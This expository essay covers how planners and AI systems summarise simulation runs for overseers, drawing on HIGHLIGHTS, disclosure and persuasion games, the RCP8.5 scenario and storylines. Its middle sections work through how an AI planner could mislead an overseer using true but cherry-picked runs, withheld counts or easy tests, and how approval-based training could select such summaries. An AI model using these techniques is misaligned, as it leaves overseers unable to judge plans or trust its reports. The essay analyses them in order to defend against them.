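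Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, asked how useful people find these descriptions. The experts they interviewed found scenarios from traditional, qualitative planning easier to understand and better for deciding what to look at. They thought scenarios from simulations contained more relevant information and were better for weighing trade-offs and making a choice. In two experiments, users also liked boxes that combined several inputs into one condition, but mainly when the inputs were similar in kind. Such boxes can be both simpler and more accurate. For example, users would probably accept a combined measure of rainfall and river height more readily than one of river height and car ownership.

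### The moments when a choice matters most

Some planners learn a policy, which gives an action for every situation that might come up, instead of producing a fixed plan. The overseer has to decide whether to trust it, and strategy summarization is meant to help by showing what the policy does in a few well-chosen moments.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose moments in which the decision makes a big difference. A learned agent typically estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, meaning the total reward it expects if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. The importance of a situation is the gap between its best and worst actions:

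$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The gap in arrival time between the options is small on an empty road and large at the last exit before a long stretch of motorway. The HIGHLIGHTS program runs 50 simulations and keeps the five most important moments, along with what happened just before and after each.

Amir and Amir tested this by training three computer players of a Pac-Man game for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The players averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched clips of two players at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus of 10 cents for each correct choice. With clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of picking the better player were 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The clips from the start were particularly misleading when people compared the best player with the worst. Amir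 and Amir suspect that the best player took more risks early on and that viewers mistook this for bad play.

The most important moments may all be alike, so Amir and Amir also built a version that compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. In a second experiment, with 48 people, this version raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold over ordinary HIGHLIGHTS for the two weakest players, the hardest pair to tell apart. It made no clear difference for the other pairs.

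The viewers' confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see only a short summary don't know what it leaves out. Some viewers also based their choice on one event, such as a player being caught by a ghost. HIGHLIGHTS picks moments by importance, not frequency, so Amir and Amir recommend that a summary also show how likely each situation is.

A bigger problem for an overseer is that the values come from the agent. Suppose the evacuation planner learned a policy with its usual goal of leaving nobody stranded, and one household has already missed its chance to get out. The run now counts as a failure whatever happens next, so every later action has a value of zero and every later moment has an importance of zero. HIGHLIGHTS would never show the overseer those moments, even though the next order might decide whether 40 people are stranded or 2,000.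 Amir and Amir raise a milder version of this worry, that a poor agent may not recognise the situations people care about. They suggest taking the values from several agents, which would help only if those agents had different goals or better judgement.

Which clips to show also depends on how viewers interpret them. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared two ways of predicting what an agent will do in a new situation. One is to find the most similar example and assume the agent will do the same again, and the other is to infer the agent's goal from the examples and predict the action that would serve it. Lage and colleagues wrote a program for each method and chose a set of examples to suit it. In a simulation of HIV treatment, the programs predicted 67 and 78 per cent of the test decisions correctly from the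 examples chosen for them, and 33 per cent from the set chosen for the other program.

They then gave the examples to 147 people. In the HIV task, 78 per cent of participants said they had looked for similar cases. Those who saw examples chosen for that approach predicted 45 per cent of the decisions correctly, compared with 33 per cent for those who saw the other set and 25 per cent for guessing. In a simpler task, moving an agent around a grid of coloured squares, the choice of examples made no difference (38 and 37 per cent). But participants who described working out the agent's goal were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those who described looking for similar cases.

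The best examples therefore depend on the reader as well as on the runs. After reading about three runs in which Plan A gets everyone over the bridge, one overseer might expect the same next time, while another might wrongly conclude that the planner's goal is to strand as few people as possible. A run in which the planner loses one household and then does nothing to limit the damage would correct that mistake, but a rule that selects runs only by how common or how bad their outcomes are might leave it out.

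### Matching the rule to the decision

When the choice is between fixed plans, the overseer's own goal usually determines what the summary should describe. The mayor needs one probability for each plan, and the fire chief needs two averages. It is harder to summarise the runs for the minister, who dreads large disasters. The averages of the worst 5 per cent of runs make Plan A look 11 times worse than Plan B. That is much closer to the minister's own figure of 39 than the plain averages are, but still too low. If several people with different goals have to agree, a weighted set of runs is probably the safest choice, because each of them can use it for their own calculations. The set should include the worst kind of outcome even if the distance formula would drop it.

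An overseer who can still change the plan should get the conditions under which it fails, with their coverage and density. If nobody can credibly estimate the probability of those conditions, the writer may have to describe them without one, as climate scientists do with storylines. For someone who will supervise a learned policy and may have to take over from it, the moments when a decision matters most are more useful, as long as the values used to select those moments reflect the overseer's goal and not only the planner's.

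Whichever rule the overseer prefers, it's best to choose it before the planner runs anything. Two of the five rules in the table at the start favour Plan A and three favour Plan B, so a writer who picks the rule after the runs can make either plan look better.

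## How can a summary mislead when every sentence in it is true?

Suppose the overseer asks to see three of Plan A's 10,000 runs and lets the planner choose them. The planner can't invent or alter a run, because the overseer can look each one up in the run log. If the planner is trying to get Plan A approved, it will show three runs in which everyone crosses the bridge.

All three runs are real, but the overseer learns almost nothing from them. Even a plan that gets everyone out only once in 1,000 runs, on average, would have a 99.7 per cent chance of producing at least three perfect runs in 10,000. Whether showing only these three misleads the overseer depends on what they conclude about the other 9,997. Economists study this problem with games between a sender, who has information, and a receiver, who has to make a decision.

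### Why hiding bad news may not work

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a market in which buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product. If people receiving information think this way, the sender gains nothing by withholding it. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains why with an example about grades. Students have grade averages spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and each can either reveal the true figure or say nothing. Suppose only those with 3.8 or more reveal it. An employer should then guess 2.9 for a silent student, the middle of the remaining range, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better by revealing their average. Once they do, the guess for a silent student falls to 2.45, and the next group has reason to reveal theirs. This process,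 which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst students have no reason to speak.

The same reasoning applies to the number of runs in which the bridge closes early. If the overseer knows that the planner has counted them but the summary omits the number, the overseer should assume the worst possible number. A planner with any better number would then gain by reporting it.

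Unravelling requires a sender who is free to reveal everything, though, and the planner can show only three runs. It has to leave out the other 9,997 whatever they contain, so their absence isn't suspicious. A count of early closures takes up only one line, so an overseer should worry more if the count is missing than if a particular run is.

Even one line takes up space on a crowded page, and Smith shows that a drawback to disclosure is enough to stop the unravelling early. If revealing a grade is as bad for a student as losing 0.1 grade points, everyone with a grade below 2.2 stays silent.

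### When the overseer doesn't know what the planner knows

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing future earnings. In the model Smith presents from this work, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none. Investors can't tell them apart from managers who are hiding bad news, so shares in the companies with hidden bad news are priced too high.

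A planner could benefit in the same way. Suppose the fire chief wants the fewest people stranded on average. The chief knows everything about the two plans except how many times in 10,000 the bridge would close early, and any number from 0 to 400 seems equally likely. The chief also thinks there is an even chance that the planner never simulated early closures, in which case the best guess is 200.

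If the summary doesn't mention closures, the chief has to allow for both explanations. Let $T$ be the chief's estimate after reading such a summary. A planner that has a count will report it if it is below $T$ and withhold it if it is above, so

$$T = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 200 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac{400-T}{400} \times \tfrac{400+T}{2}}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac{400-T}{400}}$$

The first term in the numerator covers planners with no count. The second covers planners with a count above $T$. In that term, $(400-T)/400$ is the chance of such a count, and $(400+T)/2$ is its average. The denominator is the total chance of silence. The solution is $T \approx 234$.

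With 234 closures, Plan A would strand 52.9 people on average, just under Plan B's 53, so the chief approves Plan A. The planner actually counted 300 closures, and the chief would have chosen Plan B if the summary had given that number. The chief approves Plan A despite reasoning correctly and fully expecting planners to hide bad news.

If the chief had been 80 per cent sure that the planner had a count, the planner's silence would have raised the chief's estimate to 276 closures and Plan A's average to 61, and the chief would have chosen Plan B. So it helps a great deal if the simulator publishes a list of everything the planner simulated, even before anyone reads the results.

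In *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, Escudé (2026) analyses a sender who learns in secret but has limited room to misreport. He finds that the receiver is as sceptical as possible and ends up learning everything the sender discovered. But a planner that never simulates an early closure has discovered nothing about it for the receiver to learn.

### Readers who are too trusting

These models assume that receivers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game between a sender and a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, so the unravelling was incomplete. Jin and colleagues also asked both sides what they believed. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. Senders' beliefs about how receivers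 would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld.

The lack of feedback is a problem in flood planning. A receiver in a laboratory can play many rounds and see the hidden answer after each one, but a fire chief may approve only a handful of evacuation plans in a career and see one of them used. A chief who ignored the omission would still expect 200 closures, estimate Plan A's average at 46 and approve the plan with some confidence.

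An article on the research portal VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when information is left out. A standard form would probably do this better than a warning, because if every summary has a line for the worst run and a line for the number of early closures, the overseer can see when the planner has left one blank.

### What the best runs can reveal

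An overseer who knows that the planner always shows its best runs can take that into account when judging them. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) asked whether someone who makes this adjustment learns more from the best few results or from the same number of random ones. The answer depends on how the results vary.

In the simplest case, every result is the plan's true quality plus some random noise, and the overseer sees only the best of ten. That result overstates the plan's quality on average, but the overseer can calculate the average overstatement and subtract it. The remaining error depends on how much the best result varies from one batch of ten to the next. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten has a standard deviation of 0.59, so it is a better guide to quality than a single random result.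 If the noise follows an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, which has a longer upper tail, the best of ten has a standard deviation of 1.24 and is a worse guide than a single random result.

More runs strengthen these effects. In a later version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues show that as the number of results grows without limit, the best one fully reveals the true quality if the noise is normal, but still leaves some uncertainty if the noise is exponential.

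The overseer needs to know how many runs the planner chose from. With normal noise, the best result from ten runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations too high, and the best from 10,000 is 3.9 too high. An overseer who assumes ten runs when there were 10,000 will overrate the plan by more than two standard deviations. But Di Tillio and colleagues find that selection can help even an unsuspecting reader who was strongly inclined to reject. Such a reader approves both good and bad plans more often, and the benefit of the extra good approvals can outweigh the harm of the extra bad ones.

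Relying on any of this for the evacuation would be unsafe, because it depends on a better plan being better in every run. Plan A's successful runs don't show what happens when the bridge closes.

*When Samples Are Strategically Selected* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019) gives an example closer to the overseer's problem. A professor wants the head of department to interview a candidate and picks one of the candidate's 50 papers for the head to read. Suppose 5 per cent of a strong candidate's papers are excellent, compared with 0.5 per cent of a weak candidate's. The professor can then find an excellent paper for 92 per cent of strong candidates and 22 per cent of weak ones, so the head learns a lot from the paper chosen. But if the shares are 95 and 5 per cent, the professor can find one for practically every strong candidate and for 92 per cent of weak ones. Perfect evacuations are common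 in Plan A's runs, so the overseer learns very little from seeing a few of them.

### A test designed to win approval

A planner that has to publish every result can still choose which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge to show how much this choice can help the one making it. The numbers in that example apply equally well to a planner and an overseer.

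Suppose 30 per cent of plans are safe, and the overseer approves any plan that is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe. With no report, the overseer rejects everything. With a test that perfectly separates safe plans from unsafe ones, the overseer approves 30 per cent. The planner does best with a test that every safe plan passes and that three in seven unsafe plans also pass. It might get this by simulating a moderate flood instead of a severe one. Out of 100 plans, the results are:

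| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plans | 30 | 0 |
| Unsafe plans | 30 | 40 |

A plan that passes the test is exactly 50 per cent likely to be safe, so the overseer approves it. The planner gets 60 of 100 plans approved, even though the overseer knows that only 30 of the 100 are safe, how the test works and why the planner chose it.

The test doesn't help the overseer make more correct decisions than rejecting every plan unseen. Of 100 plans, 70 are unsafe, so rejecting them all would be right 70 times. With the test, the overseer is right about the 30 safe plans that pass and the 40 unsafe plans that fail, which is also 70.

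A stricter overseer would do better. If approval required 90 per cent confidence, the planner could get at most 3 unsafe plans approved along with the 30 safe ones, and the overseer would be right about 97 plans out of 100. But this threshold is hard to stick to, because an overseer who really only needs 50 per cent confidence will be tempted to approve a plan that is 60 per cent likely to be safe.

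Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or conceal a result once it is known. Frechette (2017) presented an experiment that varies this assumption. The sender chooses a rule for what to tell the receiver about the colour of a ball, then sees the ball and can secretly revise the rule. The original rule applies with a probability that the experimenters set. At 100 per cent the sender is fully committed, as in the persuasion model, and at zero the sender can decide what to reveal after seeing the ball, as in the disclosure games.

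A complete run log moves the planner towards full commitment, because the planner can no longer hide a failed test. But the log doesn't prevent the planner from designing tests to be easy.

### Rules that protect the overseer

The overseer, or somebody independent of the planner, should choose both the scenarios and the rule for picking runs. Fixing that rule before the planner runs anything isn't enough. In the persuasion model, the planner fixes the test in advance, reports the result honestly and still gets 30 unsafe plans approved.

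Asking for the worst run can fail for the same reason as asking for the best paper. Suppose the bridge closes early in 3 per cent of runs under Plan A and in 0.03 per cent under a much safer plan. In a batch of 100 runs, the worst run would include an early closure 95 per cent of the time for Plan A and 3 per cent of the time for the safer plan. In a batch of 10,000, it would include one almost every time for Plan A and 95 per cent of the time for the safer plan, so the overseer could hardly tell the plans apart by their worst runs.

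Zhang and colleagues propose adding an irrelevant requirement, an odd but effective remedy. The head of department could insist that the 42nd letter of the paper be a vowel. In their example with shares of 95 and 5 per cent, a requirement that one paper in 20 meets by chance leaves 92 per cent of strong candidates with a suitable paper but only 12 per cent of weak ones. An overseer could ask for the worst run among those whose serial number ends in 42, which narrows 10,000 runs back down to 100. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing the requirement shortly before the decision, so that nobody can prepare for it.

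The overseer can also choose what to check after the planner has made its claims. Suppose a summary falsely states that Plan A never strands more than 40 people. Three runs chosen by the planner will support the claim, and even three random runs will support it 91 per cent of the time, but one run in which the bridge closes early refutes it. The overseer has to think of the bridge and be able to search the log for it, so local knowledge may help more here than a large sample.

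Under strict rules, a summary may omit a danger that the planner found but nobody thought to ask about. A sensible form would therefore leave space after the required lines for the planner to add anything else.

### Selection without intent

A summary can mislead without anyone intending it to. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that the winning bids in an auction are a selected sample, because they are the highest, even though the bidders don't care what an outside observer concludes from them.

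Training can select summaries in much the same way. Suppose developers train a language model to write summaries and reward it whenever the overseer approves the plan. At first, the model is equally likely to write about the 82 per cent success rate, the two averages or the closed bridge. The overseer approves Plan A after reading these summaries 80, 40 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively, and each round of training makes each kind of summary more common in proportion to its approval rate. After five rounds, 97 per cent of the model's summaries would be about the 82 per cent success rate.

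Real training is more complicated, but in this example the outcome doesn't depend on anyone planning to deceive. Fact-checking wouldn't prevent it, because all three accounts are accurate. Developers could instead reward the model when someone who has read the summary correctly predicts how a new run will go, which would remove the advantage of leaving out the bridge.

### When is it acceptable to simplify?

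Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, compare an AI system to a physician, who explains a diagnosis more technically to a colleague than to a patient. They argue that whether people can follow an explanation depends on what they already believe, so the system needs a model of its listener's beliefs. By this reasoning, a planner should tell the mayor and the fire chief different things about Plan A.

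A planner would need the same model of the listener to manipulate them. A planner whose model shows that the fire chief cares about averages can put the averages first, or leave them out because they favour Plan B. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They note that people regard some white lies as good for social life, but they doubt whether we want AI systems to tell them. They want designers to build systems that understand people's beliefs without exploiting those beliefs to cause harm.

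The physician's two explanations are acceptable partly because the patient could hear the technical one without feeling cheated. This suggests testing a tailored summary by asking whether its reader would decide differently after seeing the version written for someone else. Rounding 82 per cent to "about four in five" passes this test, but giving the fire chief only the mayor's 82 per cent fails because the chief would switch to Plan B after seeing the averages. Overseers could apply the test themselves if the planner had to show every version to everyone.

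The case is harder when an overseer might react badly to the truth. Suppose the planner predicts that a mayor who reads about 2,000 people stranded will hesitate for an hour, and that the delay will lead to more deaths than the bridge would. Leaving out the 2,000 might then save lives. But the mayor would have no way to check that prediction and would lose the chance to send boats. By adding one sentence, the planner could include both the 2,000 stranded people and the predicted deaths from an hour's delay.

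## How do climate scientists present a few scenarios from many simulations?

Climate scientists have spent decades reducing large sets of simulations to a few lines on a chart. Every six or seven years, modelling groups around the world simulate the coming century using the same short list of scenarios. They coordinate this work through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses the results in its reports. The seventh round, CMIP7, began in spring 2026. This round leaves out RCP8.5, the best-known scenario of earlier rounds, which many researchers had mistaken for a forecast.

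### Chosen emissions and simulated warming

Each line on the chart comes from two steps. Energy and economic modellers first write a story about population, technology and climate policy, and use a program called an integrated assessment model to turn it into yearly emissions. Climate modellers then calculate how much those emissions would warm the planet. They get a range of answers because nobody knows exactly how sensitive the climate is or how much of the carbon dioxide will stay in the air.

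The emissions path is the scenario, and each simulation of its effects is a run. People choose the world's energy policy, so climate models don't draw it at random, just as LifeSim, the flood model, never draws the flood at random.

In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the Medium scenario, in which the climate policies of 2025 continue unchanged, through 841 versions of a simple climate model named FaIR. The versions differ in how strongly the climate and the carbon cycle respond, but all must fit the warming observed so far. In the median run, the world in 2100 is 2.9°C warmer than in 1850–1900. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 2.2 to 3.9°C.

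If emissions follow the Medium scenario, the model gives about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 4°C by 2100. The overall chance of 4°C also depends on how likely the world is to follow that scenario. All 841 versions of the model have the same basic structure, so they could share errors that the range of results doesn't reflect.

Earlier rounds of CMIP left out part of the spread in model results. The organisers gave every climate model the same carbon dioxide concentrations, so differences in how much carbon the models' land and oceans absorb did not affect the results. When researchers instead gave the models the emissions behind RCP8.5, concentrations came out 44 parts per million higher on average (Hausfather, 2019, *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*). For CMIP7, the organisers have asked modelling groups to start from emissions if their models can do so.

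The list of scenarios is short because full climate models take a lot of computing time to run. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) settled on seven scenarios after several rounds of consultation. They could not simply have used scenario reduction, the method used to pick 0 and 2,000 to represent Plan A, because it needs a probability for every scenario on the long list, and there are no agreed probabilities for future emissions.

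### How RCP8.5 lost its label

After the IPCC's 2007 report, climate modellers wanted new scenarios by 2010. Energy modellers couldn't write full stories about society by then, so they supplied four interim paths of greenhouse gas concentrations, called representative concentration pathways (RCPs), and planned to add the stories later. The stories came out in 2017, about five years late.

The highest path was RCP8.5, named for the extra heating of the Earth it reaches in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) published it as a high path compared with others in the literature. It was also a baseline, meaning it assumed no climate policy, and was at about the 90th percentile of the baselines available at the time. The developers of the RCPs wrote that they attached "no likelihood or preference" to any of the four RCPs.

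Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario". They meant that it was at the high end of what might happen without climate policy, but many readers took it as what would happen. Riahi told Hausfather in 2019, "I wished I would have been clearer".

The mistake was easy to make because the other three paths all included some climate policy. A researcher who wanted to compare action with inaction had only one path that could represent inaction. Richard Moss and colleagues, who described the plan for the RCPs in 2010, had warned against this comparison. The four paths rested on different assumptions about society and technology, so the difference between two of them didn't measure the effect of policy.

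The climate modellers who received RCP8.5 had little need to know where it ranked. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, explains that they want a low, a middle and a high path, and care less about the reasons behind each. A climate model gives the same result for the same emissions, whether the story behind them is typical or extreme. Researchers who studied the effects on crops or coasts then used the climate models' output, which put them a step further from the people who knew the ranking. Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Norway, told Hausfather that only a "vanishingly small number" of modellers on either side still understood the background.

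Hundreds of papers called RCP8.5 business as usual. Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, counts 105,000 papers on Google Scholar that mention it and suspects that most of them misuse it. The count alone doesn't prove that, because a worst case has proper uses. For example, the last IPCC assessment averaged models when they reached 3 or 4°C of warming, and Schmidt notes that in practice only runs with RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, got that far. Ice-sheet modellers also learned from RCP8.5 that, even under its conditions, none of their models melted Greenland as fast as it has been observed to melt.

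Problems arose when people used a worst case as a forecast. According to Schmidt, consultants and banks have treated CMIP projections as predictions, and people planning for climate change have often assumed that one path was the most likely. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, called the misuse of scenarios in climate research "pervasive and consequential".

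Early criticism of RCP8.5 focused on its coal use, which rises about fivefold by 2100. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had that much recoverable coal. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible".

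### What its retirement shows

The IPCC doesn't develop or own climate scenarios, and a scenario isn't a forecast. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) make both points in *Factcheck*, responding to President Trump's May 2026 post claiming that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Replacing the scenarios is also routine, since every round of CMIP gets a new set.

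A more serious dispute is whether climate action made RCP8.5 implausible or whether it always was. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Chris Smith, one of their co-authors, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". In the decade before RCP8.5 was published, global emissions had grown by 30 per cent and coal use by nearly half.

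In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, Pielke compares the reasoning to forecasting his son's height. His son grew from 5 to 6 feet between ages 12 and 16, and at that rate would have been 9 feet tall at 28. Liebreich objects to saying that RCP8.5 is "no longer" plausible. He calls that wording a fig leaf for people who used the scenario for too long.

It is hard to judge whether a scenario is plausible from how much fossil fuel it burns. The highest of the new scenarios also burns considerably more than the world's known reserves. Van Vuuren and colleagues still consider it plausible because it burns much less than the estimated total resources, which include undiscovered deposits and those too expensive to extract today.

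In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster estimate how much of the drop in projected warming is real progress. The SSP5-8.5 scenario leads to about 4.6°C of warming in 2100 and the Medium scenario to 2.9°C, a gap of 1.7°C. They consider the average of the published baselines, about 3.5°C, a more justifiable guess than SSP5-8.5 at where the world was heading, so they credit policy and technology with about 0.7°C of the gap. The remaining 1.0°C corrects a misreading of what SSP5-8.5 stood for.

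The 0.7°C figure is rough. Hausfather and colleagues calculated it in May from a provisional version of Medium, and the September figure of 2.9°C would make it 0.6°C. Nobody can observe the world that would have developed otherwise, and averaging the baselines treats them as random draws from the possible futures, which they aren't. But the International Energy Agency and the research group Climate Action Tracker made similar estimates of 3.5 and 3.6°C before the 2015 Paris Agreement. Hausfather and colleagues add that their baselines already include some of the fall in clean energy costs since 2011, which would make 0.7°C too low.

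The estimate of 0.7 doesn't depend on RCP8.5, so it would still hold even if Pielke is right that RCP8.5 was never plausible. The two sides mostly disagree about how much credit for climate policy the word "become" implies.

Retiring the highest-emissions scenario also doesn't rule out very high warming. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* warns that the new top scenario could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate is more sensitive than the best estimate. A headline saying scientists have scrapped the worst case is true of emissions, but readers will probably think it refers to temperature.

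### Seven scenarios without probabilities

Hausfather ran all seven CMIP7 scenarios through the same 841 versions of FaIR. Full climate models may give somewhat different results.

| Scenario | Emissions | Warming in 2100, median (5–95 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, with current policies rolled back | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Like High until mid-century, then down to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
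| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then down to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Low enough to keep warming likely below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming passes 1.5°C by more than in Very Low, then large-scale removal of carbon dioxide brings it down | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

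The scenarios are named for their emissions, not their warming. These names are an improvement on codes such as SSP5-8.5 but can still mislead. High-to-Low ends the century slightly cooler than Medium. If the climate is very sensitive, Medium emissions would lead to 3.9°C of warming, more than the 3.3°C typical of High emissions.

A summary's end date also affects how much risk it shows. Under the Medium scenario, the chance of passing 4°C is about 3 per cent by 2100 and about 25 per cent by 2150, so a summary that stops at 2100 leaves out most of that risk.

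Van Vuuren and colleagues require every scenario to be plausible, meaning it has a non-negligible likelihood, but they don't give any probabilities. Other researchers have produced probabilistic forecasts of emissions, but Van Vuuren and colleagues say these depend on subjective judgements that the research community doesn't widely share. They also say that Medium "should not be considered as a 'most likely' scenario".

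A reader who wants to know the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 therefore has to supply the missing numbers. Suppose the reader thinks that only Medium and High are possible, and gives High a probability of $p$. Under High the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 is about 60 per cent, so the overall chance is

$$0.25\,(1-p) + 0.60\,p$$

The answer is about 29 per cent if $p$ is 10 per cent, and about 43 per cent if $p$ is 50 per cent. The 841 versions of the model can't narrow this down, because the uncertainty is about people.

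Disagreement among experts is one reason to leave $p$ blank. Another is that some readers will help to decide it.

The mayor choosing between Plan A and Plan B doesn't need to know the probability of choosing Plan A, and a government setting climate policy is in a similar position with High and Low. But a town deciding how high to build its sea wall controls almost none of the world's emissions, so for the town the scenarios are more like the bridge closing early than like two plans. Any height it chooses implies a judgment about how likely each scenario is.

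Readers have already begun to fill the gap. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, quotes the warning about Medium and proposes the range from Medium-to-Low to Medium as a reference, partly because other projections of current policy are lower than Medium. He also predicts that some people will ignore the warning that High is not a baseline. Hausfather, who disagrees with Pielke about much else, thinks policies will probably continue to strengthen, which would also put the world below Medium. A town council reading the table would not learn of either view.

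The designers expect High and Very Low to be less likely than the scenarios in between, and calling SSP5-8.5 implausible is also a judgement about probability. They express these judgements in words, which readers may interpret as very different probabilities.

Even poor probability estimates might have prevented the confusion over RCP8.5. Hausfather reported two in 2019. Energy experts gave the scenario a 5 per cent chance among the possible worlds without climate policy, while a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus gave a 35 per cent chance of exceeding it by the end of the century. The estimates are far apart and don't measure quite the same thing. But if both had appeared whenever RCP8.5 was mentioned, few people could have called it the expected outcome. A range of expert estimates that shows where they disagree would probably serve the town better than no estimate.

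### Storylines

Some climate scientists avoid probabilities for the physical climate as well as for emissions. In *Storylines*, Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) define a storyline as a physically consistent account of how past events unfolded or how future ones plausibly could. They focus on what drives the events and whether those drivers are plausible, without assessing how probable the storyline is.

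One purpose is to make people aware of a risk. Shepherd and colleagues argue that people respond more readily to events than to odds, citing New York's subway as an example. A 1995 report warned that a hurricane could flood the station at South Ferry. The city opened a new station there in 2009, at a cost of about $550 million, without substantial flood protection. Hurricane Sandy flooded it three years later, and it didn't reopen until 2017. The warnings did influence emergency planning, though. Staff removed signal equipment from the tunnels before the storm, which arguably got most of the subway running within a week instead of a month. The example only partly supports the use of storylines, because the studies that failed to get the station protected had also simulated specific storms.

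Storylines can also help with a decision by working backwards from a possible failure. Researchers and water managers on the Upper Colorado River used three regional climate simulations to test the water supply with and without a proposed legal measure. To the "hotter and drier" storyline they added what might come with the heat, such as wildfires, beetle infestations and dust on the snow. An overseer could do the same with the bridge by starting from its closure and asking what else would go wrong that night.

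A third use is to separate what scientists know well from what they don't. They are fairly confident that a warmer atmosphere holds more moisture, but their models differ on how winds and storm tracks will shift. Averaging the models can then hide the changes they project. Suppose that in half the models storms move north and a region gets 20 per cent wetter, while in the other half they move south and it gets 20 per cent drier. The average is no change, which no model projects, just as no run of Plan A strands 66 people. A water company that planned for the average would be ready for neither floods nor drought. Given two storylines, one wet and one dry, it could see the need to prepare for both.

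The last purpose is to explore events that the models may not be able to produce. In October 2011, warm rain fell on fresh snow in the Swiss Alps and caused floods and mudflows. Weather forecasters missed the event because their models didn't capture a local air circulation that helped give one side of a valley more than three times as much rain as the other. Extra runs of those models would not have revealed it, but a storyline based on that day can include it. Scientists can then use the storyline to study what the same weather would do in a warmer climate.

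Shepherd and colleagues acknowledge that people may dismiss storylines as anecdotal and therefore unscientific, but readers might also believe them too readily. The researchers describe how availability bias leads people to underestimate the risk of a disaster they haven't experienced and overestimate the risk of one they recently have. They want storylines to substitute for the missing experience. But a storyline that works as well as experience could make readers overestimate the risk instead, with no probability to check their impression against. RCP8.5 was an emissions path, not a storyline of this kind, but its developers also declined to say how likely it was, and readers judged its likelihood for themselves.

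Readers who see both a wet future and a dry one are less likely to take either storyline as the forecast. A storyline can also carry a label other than a probability. Shepherd and colleagues suggest statements that a reader can check, such as "worldwide at least one similar event occurred before". The Swiss civil protection office prepares three storylines of increasing severity for each hazard, so that readers see the worst one alongside milder ones.

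A summary should still include a probability when one is available. The planner counted 300 early closures in 10,000 runs, so a story about the bridge should include the 3 per cent. If a dam upstream could also fail but the simulator doesn't model it, the summary can describe that failure only as a storyline and should say that nobody has estimated its probability. Otherwise, an overseer may assume that the 3 per cent covers both the bridge and the dam.

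## How do military planners report the results of repeated war games?

Military staffs also present a few possible futures without probabilities, but to a commander who must choose a plan. They test plans in war games, which are simulations where people or programs play the opposing sides. Blue is normally the staff's own side and Red is the enemy. War games take so long that a staff may play each plan only once. Two well-known public studies of a conflict over Taiwan used about two dozen games each.

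### Comparing courses of action

Planners call each candidate plan a course of action. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)* sets out the American procedure in seven steps. The staff receives the task, analyses the mission, develops several courses of action, war-games them, compares them, asks the commander to approve one and writes the order. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* added a requirement that the highest regional headquarters give the Secretary of Defense more than one feasible option.

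In each cycle of the war-gaming step, Blue acts, Red reacts, and Blue responds. This gives the staff one account of how the plan might unfold, including losses, shortages and decisions. To compare plans, staffs often score each one against a list of criteria and add up the scores.

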